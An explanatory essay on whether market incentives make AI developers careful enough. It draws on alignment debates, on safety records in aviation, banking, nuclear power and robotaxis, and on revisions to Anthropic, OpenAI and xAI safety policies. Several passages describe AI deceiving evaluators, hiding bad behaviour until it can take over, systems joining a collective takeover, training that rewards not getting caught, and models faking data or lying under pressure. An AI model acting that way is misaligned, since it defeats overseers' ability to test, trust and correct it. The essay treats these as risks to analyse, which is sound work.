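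Yudkowsky thought good intentions were easier to achieve than alignment mindset, which he called "the real killer" because nobody could write instructions for acquiring it. He believed that any new project would in practice have to trust either him or his colleague Nate Soares to get this right, though he didn't rule out one led by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. His standard is nearly useless for regulation because an inspector can't check whether a chief scientist thinks deeply enough to meet it, the way they can check whether a server room has guards.

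The document also depends on two assumptions about how AGI would arrive. First, Yudkowsky expected a critical period of at least a year when a project's AGI could destroy the world if somebody removed its safeguards, but wasn't yet safe enough to use to stop others from building one. He thought a code leak during that period would very probably lead to disaster. Second, he expected the leaders of the first successful project to be able to veto any dangerous use of AGI anywhere.

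AI development has been gradual, with several companies competing at the frontier and each releasing a long series of models. Good security still matters, since a thief could misuse a stolen model no matter which company was ahead. The case for secrecy is weaker. It protects discoveries, but it also makes it harder for regulators to check a project and for rivals to see that the project has slowed down.

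### How much longer would a careful project take?

In *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, a page on the reference website Arbital, Yudkowsky compares two projects with the same ideas and computing power. One cuts every corner and builds an unaligned superintelligence. The other hurries where it can but is careful enough to have a better than 25% chance of success. He expects the careful project to take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less.

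The careful project therefore needs at least 50% more time than the careless one or two more years, whichever is less. It would finish at least one year behind a two-year project and at least two years behind a six-year project. A 25% chance of success is also a very low standard for something that might kill everyone, so a project that most people would call safe would presumably take longer. The security expert in *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* gives the same figures for a new kind of secure software and calls them a very optimistic minimum.

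Arbital supports the estimate with examples from engineering. A space probe needs unusually thorough testing because nobody can repair it after launch, and most of a rocket's cost goes into preventing an explosion. NASA has produced nearly bug-free software at about 100 times the usual cost per line. The developers of OpenBSD, an operating system designed for security, keep it small so that they can review all of it. A surgeon would work much faster if the patients were large plants and it were acceptable for 10% of them to die.

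For AGI, Yudkowsky expects developers to spend some of the extra time waiting for people to check the system's important decisions. They would also have to reject powerful methods they couldn't understand, and build a second AI to inspect the first. If the system did something unexpected, they would stop to find the cause instead of trying patches until it ran again.

The examples make it very plausible that a careful project would be slower, but they are weak evidence about how much slower. Yudkowsky gives them from general knowledge, without data on how long comparable projects took, and some concern money more than time. A real company also wouldn't behave like his careless project, because customers want a product that does roughly what they ask. It would do part of the alignment work anyway, so strict precautions would delay it by less than the full gap between his careless and careful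 projects, though the work that customers don't demand may well be the slowest.

The security expert argues that even if a careful method is fast, anyone can make it faster by leaving out the checks. This is convincing about the time it takes to finish a system, but a careless company may lose time later if it has to withdraw the product.

Reaching the market even one year after its rivals could easily cost a company more than the $8.75 billion that the safeguard was worth to it in the earlier worked example.

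### Problems that customers don't notice

Market pressure works best on legible problems, meaning those that are easy to notice and understand. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, argues that company leaders and officials probably won't allow an AI system's release while legible problems remain unsolved. But they may allow it while illegible problems remain, because those are obscure or easy to overlook.

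Dai argues that work on legible problems, the ones a company's leaders understand, could make a catastrophe more likely. Suppose a company won't release a model because it sometimes explains how to make a bomb, and the model also has a subtler fault that the leaders don't understand. Fixing the bomb problem removes their only reason to wait. Dai therefore thinks it is more useful to make hidden problems legible. He notes a possible reply from Christiano, that researchers may have to solve the legible problems first to learn how to solve the hidden ones.

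Several readers doubted that leaders would wait even for obvious problems to be fixed. One pointed out that about a week after xAI's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler", the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company. If leaders release systems with obvious faults, fixing those faults speeds up the release less than Dai fears. But the same evidence counts against optimists, who rely on companies to respond at least to obvious faults.

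The argument about illegible problems is also hard to test, because anyone can say that an unseen danger remains. One reader complained that Dai's essay gave no examples. Dai later listed some in *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, including people's tendency to neglect risks while trying to do good and how hard it is to win an AI race while observing safety limits. These are real concerns, but some are so broad that it is hard to know what would count as solving them.

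In the Cold Takes post *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, Holden Karnofsky imagines companies using AI for customer service. The systems give false information, insult people and explain how to do dangerous things. The companies train them to stop, complaints fall, and some people conclude that the market has taken care of safety.

The systems in his story later become good enough to do scientific research and trade on financial markets. One fakes data to make its new algorithm look better, and another makes money by breaking into bank accounts. The companies respond as before, by penalising whatever they catch and testing for similar behaviour, and incidents become rarer again. But the training has rewarded the systems for not getting caught, which isn't quite the same as rewarding honesty.

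A developer could catch fewer cases of cheating even as undetected cheating rises. Suppose a system cheats on 1,000 tasks a month and its developer catches 900 of them. After more training, it cheats on only 310 and the developer catches 10. The developer's records show a 99% drop in detected cheating, and total cheating has fallen by more than two-thirds, but undetected cheating has tripled, from 100 cases to 300.

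Karnofsky describes two difficulties in judging whether a model is safe, and names them after Lance Armstrong and King Lear. Armstrong, a cyclist, seemed clean because he hid his drug use well, and a model that passes every test might likewise be honest or might be good at hiding its dishonesty. Lear had to judge how his daughters would treat him once they had power, but could observe them only while he still had it. A model might likewise behave well while people are in control and badly once they aren't.

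Karnofsky says his story is meant more to help readers picture the danger than to prove it. The second International AI Safety Report found that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, which makes his story more plausible. MIRI also cites a January 2024 experiment in which Anthropic researchers deliberately gave a model instructions that it then hid during evaluations. The experiment proves that a model can hide bad behaviour from its testers, but it doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such a model.

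### How much can developers learn beforehand?

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky writes that alignment is deadly because people have to succeed on the "first critical try", and that they might well manage it with a hundred years and unlimited attempts. Carlsmith makes the phrase more precise, suggesting that the critical try comes when AI systems first become able to kill or disempower everyone if they choose to. From then on, people's survival depends on the AI systems' goals, because nobody could stop them.

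Carlsmith thinks people might prevent any single AI system from ever becoming able to take over, by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist it. Preventing a group of systems from becoming able to take over together would be harder, because people would probably rely on some AI systems to restrain others, and the systems doing the restraining might join the takeover. Systems might even take over without coordinating, if enough of them sought power at about the same time. Gradual progress by many companies therefore makes a single decisive project less likely, but it doesn't rule out a critical try.

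Christiano agrees with much of this in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He thinks powerful AI has a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity and that alignment has to work on the first critical try. But he says Yudkowsky often confuses this last point with the claim that developers can't learn anything from experiments and failures before then. Christiano expects them to learn a lot, because they can study deception in weak systems and will probably have AI that greatly speeds up alignment research before they have AI that could take over.

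He also disputes Yudkowsky's picture of a system that hides its abilities while it waits for an opportunity. Developers constantly train models to do impressive things, and this training weeds out models that hold back. He therefore expects many slightly less capable systems to appear before one that could overpower everyone. He sees no reason for a sudden jump from weak AI to strong AI, because developers can keep training a system as its abilities grow.

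Engineering history offers some support for learning in safer conditions first. Carlsmith mentions the moon landing, which succeeded on the first attempt after years of work on smaller problems. He adds that developers might catch an AI system trying to take over and learn from the failed attempt. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a survivable failure that developers can learn from if they find the real cause.

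Yudkowsky replied in 2026 that he had never denied that early experiments were useful. In *Irretrievability*, he argues that developers may not learn enough from them, because every experiment they survive takes place under conditions that differ from the dangerous ones. NASA learned a great deal from earlier probes and still lost the Mars Observer. Gradual change doesn't guarantee time to adapt either. German soldiers entered France one battalion at a time, but the French couldn't rebuild the Maginot Line before the next one arrived.

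The AI researcher Sam Marks replied that the disagreement was one of degree. He agrees that there will be critical tries, but expects work with weaker systems to reduce the danger substantially, and thinks Yudkowsky hasn't explained why so little of that work would carry over to stronger ones.

As an invented example, suppose developers build ten generations of AI, each of which could cause a catastrophe. The table gives the chance that at least one does.

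| Risk from the first generation | The risk never falls | The risk halves each generation |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 2% |
| 20% | 89% | 35% |

Learning greatly reduces the total risk in both rows. But if the first dangerous generation carries a 20% risk, the total is still far too high even with fast learning, because more than half of it comes before anyone has learned anything from that generation. Christiano and Marks's argument therefore depends on developers learning a lot from systems that are still too weak to cause a catastrophe.

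MIRI argues in *The Problem* that the methods developers use to make today's models behave won't be enough for AGI. Developers find failures, adjust the training and try again, which they can't do once a failure could kill everyone. They also grow a model through training instead of designing its aims, and then check only its behaviour. MIRI compares this to judging whether someone would abuse power by giving them power in a board game while they know you are watching. It argues that a superintelligent system would surely think of behaving well until it had a real chance to take over, because the strategy is so obvious.

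MIRI concludes from this that extinction is the likely result if nobody intervenes, and its research leaders put the chance above 90%. It no longer lists standards that a good company could meet. It doubts that even a well-funded crash programme could find a working solution, and it wants a worldwide halt to superintelligence development until scientists agree that it is safe. As a first step, it asks governments to prepare an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical ability to shut down frontier AI projects.

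The argument gives good reasons to doubt that good behaviour in a safe test proves good aims, but it gives much weaker support for a 90% estimate. To conclude that extinction is nearly certain, MIRI also has to assume that training will usually produce dangerous aims and that neither better methods nor other AI systems will catch them in time. A Lawfare review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, finds the book's thesis unproven for similar reasons. The thesis depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in taking over, and what happens before the first superhuman system exists.

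But people can doubt that commercial caution is enough without accepting MIRI's estimate. Christiano is far more hopeful about the science, yet he expects companies to be able to build valuable products without solving alignment. Engineers usually solve problems because their machines won't work until they do. If AI systems work well enough to sell while their aims are still unreliable, neither engineering nor the market will force a company to make those aims reliable before it builds something more powerful. Christiano thinks this makes the institutional problem vastly harder, even if the scientific problem is solvable.

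## Has commercial caution been enough in other dangerous industries?

Aircraft makers, chemical companies, nuclear operators and banks have all had strong commercial reasons to avoid disasters, but only some of them did. Their records help explain when commercial reasons are enough. The first factor is whose injuries cost a company money.

### Reputation protects customers better than bystanders

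A company's shares usually fall when the public learns that it has done harm. To find out why, economists remove the part of the fall due to the wider market, then subtract the fines, compensation and cleanup costs. They treat the rest as lost reputation, meaning the profit investors expect the company to lose because customers, suppliers and lenders trust it less.

*The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) used this method to study companies that broke environmental laws. The study covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, according to a summary by the asset manager Mirova. Shareholders' losses about equalled the legal penalties, so the companies seem to have lost little or nothing from damage to their reputations. When the researchers left out cases that first reached the press at settlement, lost reputation made up about a fifth of the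 fall in the companies' value, but they couldn't statistically distinguish that loss from zero.

Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis with the same result, and also found no significant reputational penalty in newer data. Legal penalties, the one thing that did punish polluters, had risen in dollars but fallen relative to the companies' value.

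Companies that cheat their own customers or investors lose much more than companies that harm third parties. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) examines 40 cases in which British financial authorities penalised a listed company. At that time, the authorities announced nothing until they had settled the penalty, so investors learned of the offence and the penalty on the same day. When the victims were customers or investors, the company's shares fell by an average of 2.62% over three days. When the victims were third parties, as in cases of money laundering, the shares rose by an average of 0.24%, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

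For a company worth £20 billion, these averages mean that cheating customers costs shareholders £524 million, of which only £62 million is fines and compensation. Harming third parties costs £38 million in fines, and the researchers detected no further loss. Only 14 of the 40 cases involved third parties, and the results became less certain when the researchers added cases with less clear-cut news. But the pattern matches earlier American research. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) found that companies caught falsifying their accounts lost over 7.5 times as much from damage to their reputations as from legal penalties.

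Air crashes come somewhere in between. Severin Borenstein and Martin Zimmerman (1988) looked at 62 fatal accidents with passengers on board and found that the airline's shares fell about 1.5% over two days. Passengers barely reacted while the government controlled fares and routes. After deregulation, an airline may have lost 10% to 15% of one month's traffic, mostly within two months of the crash, though that estimate is very uncertain. Krieger and Chen (2015), in *Post-accident stock returns of aircraft manufacturers based on potential fault*, found that the manufacturer's shares fall too, but only if it might be to blame.

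Armour and colleagues concluded in a column for VoxEU that regulators should impose much larger penalties when the victims are third parties, because the market won't penalise firms for that harm. The same reasoning applies to AI. A developer can expect to lose business if its chatbot cheats users, but its main incentive to prevent someone from using its model to make a biological weapon will have to be fear of the law.

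AI developers may still lose more reputation than polluters when they harm bystanders. A factory that poisons a river may make good paint, so the pollution gives buyers no reason to doubt the product. If an AI agent attacks a stranger's computers against its owner's instructions, other customers may reasonably worry about what it will do to theirs. Market pressure should therefore be stronger against loss of control than against misuse, where the model does what the customer asked.

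### Self-regulation with and without penalties

One company's accident can also hurt its rivals. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX in flight. *The “Blowout Effect”* (2025) estimates that 19 aviation firms together lost $27 billion in market value. Every airline in the sample lost value, though none was at fault. A study of one event can't fully separate that event's effect from the effects of other news, but a shared loss like this gives an industry a reason to police itself.

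The American chemical industry tried to regulate itself after 1984, when a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and most of the public didn't distinguish one company from another. In 1989 the industry's trade association created Responsible Care, a code with more than 100 management practices, and required its members to adopt it. Members set their own targets and assessed their own progress, and the association expelled nobody for falling short.

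King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme worked. They collected ten years of emissions reports from 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms, both members and non-members. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

Dirtier companies were more likely to be members of Responsible Care, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. A stricter test, which compared each firm with itself over time, found no significant effect either way, but few firms joined or left after 1990, so there were few changes in membership to study. King and Lenox are therefore cautious about claiming that membership made companies worse, and more confident that it didn't make them better. They measured toxic emissions, not accidents, so Responsible Care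 may have had benefits they didn't measure.

Toxic emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully report great progress even if the code had caused none of it. King and Lenox also warn that a shared code can make careless companies look like careful ones, and that after an accident a company can cite its membership as evidence that it wasn't negligent. An AI developer that signed a common safety standard with no outside checks would gain the same protection.

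Nuclear operators went beyond ordinary commercial caution after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Commercial caution had failed there in two ways. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* reports that the owner rushed the reactor into service on the last day of 1978 and so kept a $40 million tax break. The cleanup eventually cost about $1 billion, though nobody has shown that the rush caused the accident. The industry also hadn't shared information about the type of valve that stuck open, which had failed 11 times before at other plants, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*.

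Nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. By the time of the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, it was inspecting 104 reactors every two years, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. INPO's reports are confidential, but it can still put pressure on companies. According to a presentation published by CSIS, a Washington research institute, INPO can take a complaint to a company's board, its ratings affect insurance premiums, and its pressure can lead to a shutdown. Some members resisted during the first five years, and the industry gave INPO more authority in response.

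People disagree about why INPO worked. King and Lenox cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who credits the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the "regulatory gorilla in the closet" that could punish any company that ignored its peers. INPO twice gave the regulator its assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. Jack Devanney, a blogger critical of the regulator, instead credits mutual insurance, because American law makes reactor owners help pay for each other's serious accidents. In both explanations, the peers' power came from a law passed by Congress.

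After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, the World Association of Nuclear Operators copied the model of the US Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) internationally. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences finds that the association mostly shares information, because it has no real authority and no financial rewards to offer. The White House commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill considered a similar body for oil companies. Its co-chairman said such a body would have to be in addition to strong federal regulation, Claims Journal (2010) reported.

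INPO is an encouraging precedent for AI developers inspecting each other, but regulation limited competition between the utilities, so a plant manager who explained a mistake to a visiting inspector wasn't helping a rival win customers. AI developers lack that protection, and they guard the details of how they train their models partly because those details are worth money. The case that INPO improved safety also rests more on judgement than measurement, because the regulator tightened its own rules after 1979 and no group of similar American plants stayed outside INPO for comparison.

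### Boeing ignored a warning

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, less than five months apart, killed 346 people. They happened even though commercial aviation is one of the safest industries in the world and Boeing had strong commercial reasons to keep it that way.

Boeing designed the 737 MAX to compete with a more efficient Airbus model, and fitted it with larger engines that changed how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the plane was climbing too steeply. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. In October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight triggered MCAS repeatedly until the plane crashed into the sea.

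A US House committee reported in September 2020 that Boeing had worked hard to spare airlines the cost of training pilots in a simulator. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if such training proved necessary. This gave Boeing a reason to play down its MCAS software, which most pilots didn't know existed. The Federal Aviation Administration had delegated much of its checking to Boeing's own employees.

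After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the design could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime, or one every three years on average. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, before the software was ready. Regulators around the world then grounded the plane, and the FAA kept it grounded for 20 months.

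Boeing estimated in January 2020 that the 737 MAX crisis would cost it more than $18 billion. Had it calculated its own interests correctly, it would have paid for a second sensor and the training. The judgment-proof problem can't explain this failure, because Boeing could pay for the harm and largely did. The company misjudged the danger, and it saved money by ignoring it before the losses came.

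The system did work in the end. Investigators found the cause within months, Boeing lost a great deal of money, and the plane now flies with a corrected design. But the correction took two crashes, even though the first had left a flight recorder and a clear suspected cause.

### The banks misjudged their own risk

Alan Greenspan, who chaired the US Federal Reserve from 1987 to 2006, had long believed that banks would control their own risks because they would bear the losses. In October 2008, after Lehman Brothers collapsed and the government began rescuing other banks, he told Congress that those who had relied on lenders' self-interest, "myself especially", were in "a state of shocked disbelief".

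The banks had lent to home buyers who couldn't repay, and had turned the loans into securities that looked safe. Many banks also kept some of those securities, and Citigroup alone held $43 billion of a supposedly almost riskless kind. If the banks had only wanted to cheat their customers, they would have sold them all. Their models relied on decades in which American house prices had never fallen sharply across the whole country at once, so the banks took the lack of a past disaster as evidence that none would come.

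Outside checks by rating agencies didn't help, because the banks paid the agencies that rated their securities. The official Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011) found that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. Competition also made caution harder. In July 2007, Citigroup's chief executive, Charles Prince, told the Financial Times that the bank had to keep dancing as long as the music was playing.

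Personal losses didn't make executives careful either. *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2011) found that banks did no better in the crisis when their chief executives' interests were closer to those of shareholders. The chief executives hadn't sold their shares beforehand, which suggests they didn't see the crash coming. *The Wages of Failure* (Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann, 2010) offers a less innocent explanation. The top five executives at Lehman and at Bear Stearns, another failed bank, together took out about $2.4 billion in bonuses and share sales between 2000 and 2008, so they had profited from the risks even though they lost heavily at the end.

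The crisis is strong evidence against Greenspan's assumption that a company will avoid ruin because ruin would hurt it. The company also has to know which of its activities could ruin it. The crisis isn't a pure test of commercial caution, though, because government policy encouraged home lending, and some banks and their creditors probably expected a rescue.

### Cruise lost its permit and Waymo kept driving

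Self-driving cars are the most favourable example for optimists, and the closest to AI. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later, saying the company had left out the dragging when it described the crash. Cruise's own lawyers later found that employees had tried to play officials the full video over a poor internet connection and then hadn't mentioned what it showed. The chief executive resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine other leaders and laid off a quarter of its staff. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024 after spending more than $10 billion.

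Cruise's fines came to only about $2 million. The victim was a bystander, and the state took Cruise's cars off the road before riders had time to leave the company. The case fits the share-price studies, which found that when a company hurts outsiders, most of the punishment comes from the law. It also shows that a company can fear losing its licence much more than paying a fine.

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, faced the same regulators and expanded more slowly. By June 2025 its cars had driven 96 million miles without a human driver. Waymo's own analysis found that they had 91% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. Outsiders can check the numbers because a federal order requires Waymo to report crashes.

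Waymo still makes mistakes that outsiders have to catch. In late 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that the company's cars had illegally passed stopped school buses 19 times that school year, at least five of them after Waymo had updated the software to prevent it. The district could tell that the update hadn't worked because cameras on the buses had recorded each violation. Waymo issued a recall in December.

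### How much of this applies to AGI?

The table is a rough comparison of what each industry had to learn from and who could force it to act.

| Case | Frequent small failures? | Quick to find the cause? | Who gets hurt? | Outside regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis | Yes | Yes, from cameras and logs | Riders and other road users | Can suspend a permit within weeks |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Few before the first crash | Yes, from flight recorders | The airlines' passengers | Strong, but relied on Boeing's staff |
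| Nuclear plants after 1979 | Yes, and operators share them | Usually | Mainly owners and neighbours | Strong |
| Chemical emissions | Yes | Often slow | Mainly neighbours | Collects data and enforces legal limits |
| Banks before 2008 | Few while house prices rose | Slow | Customers, shareholders and the public | Trusted the banks' self-interest |
| Frontier AI in 2026 | Yes | Partly | Users and outsiders | No US agency licenses models |

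The industries that did best had many small failures, could trace their causes, and answered to somebody who could stop them from operating. Companies tend to be more careful when their failures hurt their own customers, but that wasn't enough for Boeing or the banks, which both hurt people they did business with. A few cases can't establish which feature matters most, and a different choice of industries might show a different pattern.

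Present AI systems have the first feature, since models invent facts, delete files and cheat on tests every day, and developers see millions of conversations. Finding the cause of a failure is harder than it is with a car. Logs can show which commands an agent gave, but the reason lies in training that even its developers only partly understand. Unlike a flight recorder, models can also increasingly detect when investigators are watching, which makes their behavior harder to investigate.

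AGI would probably keep producing small failures, and developers could keep learning from them, but frequent small failures are weak evidence about rare large ones. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculated that self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they kill people no more often than American drivers do. Even Waymo's 96 million miles fall well short of that.

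The same statistics apply to catastrophes. Suppose developers release 100 powerful models and none causes a catastrophe. If each release had carried a 3% risk, the chance of that record would have been 0.97^100, or about 5%. The record is therefore good evidence against risks of 3% or more per release. But if the risk were 1%, the chance of the same record would be 37%, and almost anyone would consider a 1% risk far too high. The calculation also assumes that every release is equally dangerous, whereas the next model is usually more capable than the ones that produced the record.

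People also can't find a disaster that killed everyone in their own history, because nobody would have survived to record it. If they estimate the danger of such disasters from that history, they will tend to put it too low. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom make this argument about asteroids and supervolcanoes in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010).

Small accidents are most useful when they share a cause with the large one. The 11 valve failures before Three Mile Island involved the same fault that later helped to melt the reactor there, and operators who had studied them could have prevented the accident. By contrast, on the day the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in April 2010, killing 11 people, managers were on board to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury serious enough to keep anybody off work. The crew had become good at preventing falls and crushed fingers,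 but that record gave managers almost no information about the pressure in the well.

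## Have AI developers kept their safety promises?

Frontier developers have promised safeguards that no law required, and anyone can compare those promises with what the developers did. Keeping an easy promise is weak evidence of how a company will behave under pressure, so the useful cases are those in which caution would have meant losing sales, time or a lead over a rival.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

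In September 2023 Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy. A safety framework sets out which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic defined several AI Safety Levels, each a set of safeguards that models of a given ability would need. A model that could help somebody make a biological weapon, for example, would need stronger protection against misuse and theft. Anthropic also committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, published by the AI governance research organisation GovAI.

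The policy had some success. In May 2025 Anthropic brought its level 3 safeguards into force, including software that blocks requests and answers about chemical and biological weapons. In announcing the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) says the earlier versions made it develop that software. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. This is an example of a race to the top, but Anthropic also says it could meet the level 3 standard at reasonable cost, so its promise to pause had not yet been tested by a standard that was expensive to meet.

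Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of its revisions. The table lists the main ones.

| Version | Removed or loosened | Added or tightened |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Regular testing every six months instead of every three; fewer fixed rules for tests | A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
| 2.1, March 2025 | The promise to define tests for the next safety level before building models at the current one | A threshold for helping state weapons programmes |
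| 2.2, May 2025 | Level 3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | |
| 3.0, February 2026 | The promise to pause; detailed requirements for higher safety levels | Regular risk reports, a public list of safety goals, and commitments that depend on competitors |
| 3.1, early April 2026 | | A statement that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it sees fit |
| 3.2, late April 2026 | | Power for the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |

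Some of the early changes were minor. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had broken its own rules in a few small ways, such as finishing one round of tests three days late. It deserves credit for disclosing this, though it also responded by doubling the time allowed between tests. Anthropic made the 2025 change on insiders in the same month that it introduced the level 3 safeguards. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that the dangers in question didn't depend much on theft.

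The promise to pause was also weaker than it looked. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2.0 widened this exception. Anthropic might now lower its own safeguards, and press the US government to regulate, if another developer passed or was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund point out that many people still thought the promise was binding, and that Anthropic didn't correct them.

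### Why Anthropic withdrew the promise

Since version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has separated what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still commits to maintaining its level 3 protections. Stronger measures, such as security good enough to stop a foreign government from stealing a model, are now recommendations for the industry.

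Anthropic's main reason for withdrawing the promise is that the danger to the public depends on every developer. It argues that if one company paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this had not yet happened, but it withdrew the promise because it thought this was likely.

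Another reason Anthropic gives is that its tests could no longer establish whether some models had crossed a threshold. Models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but that didn't prove they could help anybody build a weapon, and by the time slower laboratory studies ended, more powerful models were available. Governments had also done less than Anthropic had hoped, and the RAND research institute considered the highest security standard currently impossible to meet. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

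These are serious reasons, but a promise to pause is useful only when pausing is expensive, and pausing is most expensive when rivals don't pause. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause in order to prepare for that case.

Under the old policy, once a model could do the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, the company had to explain in detail how it had dealt with the risk that the model would pursue its own aims. On 10 February, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't reached that level, but said this was becoming difficult to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the threshold with a much higher one: a model that could compress two years of AI progress into a single year. However, Anthropic had just published a report on the danger of sabotage by Opus 4.6, though the old policy didn't yet require one.

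The new policy is weaker in some ways, but it also adds requirements. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a report on the risks from its models, including some it uses only internally, and explain why it went ahead. If its argument relies heavily on other companies' models being dangerous anyway, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Anthropic also publishes a list of safety goals, which it calls public goals rather than hard commitments. It writes that the work can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities", and hopes that publishing the goals will make them harder to neglect.

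An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations:

- If it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The commitment ends if Anthropic stops believing that it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will at least match their overall safety and delay until it can.
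- If a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but won't necessarily delay.

Anthropic has therefore promised to wait when it has the least to lose by waiting. Neither promise to delay applies if a careless rival is close behind, which is the situation that pessimists about competition fear most. Anthropic also warns that it often won't know enough about its rivals to tell which situation it is in.

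Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but warmed to it. They think that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. But they already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. Their strongest complaint is that Anthropic still chooses its own goals and judges its own progress. It must get an outside review only if a model is extremely capable and the public version of the report leaves out important information. They also argue that if competition prevents a company from acting alone, Anthropic should push harder for regulation, as Amodei did with his proposal in June.

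### Other developers have exceptions too

Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to Anthropic's policy, has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the danger had really changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

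Suppose a rival sells a model that will help anyone make a nerve agent. A criminal whom OpenAI refuses can use the rival's model instead, so OpenAI's strict safeguards now prevent less harm. This is a reasonable argument for relaxing safeguards against misuse, but a much weaker one for relaxing safeguards against loss of control. If one company's system might escape, a second company's unsafe system adds another danger and leaves the first in place. OpenAI also decides for itself whether it has met the conditions for the exception, so the exception is only as strict as the company's own judgement.

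The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approached danger thresholds, in some cases by making the pledges depend on what competitors do. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger action on extreme risks from AI.

The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us* reports that nine of the 12 leading AI companies set thresholds for caution and then moved them as competition grew. That is more than the institute's count of four, but both could be right because a company can move a threshold without ever having promised to pause. Some changes also make a policy clearer or stricter, and the count of nine doesn't separate those from retreats. The institute's count is better evidence because the institute names the companies and the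 kind of promise they weakened.

xAI kept its threshold and released a model that failed it. In August 2025 the company set a limit based on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure, and said it would release models only if they lied less than half the time. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, on the grounds that the limit didn't apply to a model built for coding. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* objects that losing control is arguably a greater danger with such models, because they act on their own. xAI's later Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%, just inside the limit.

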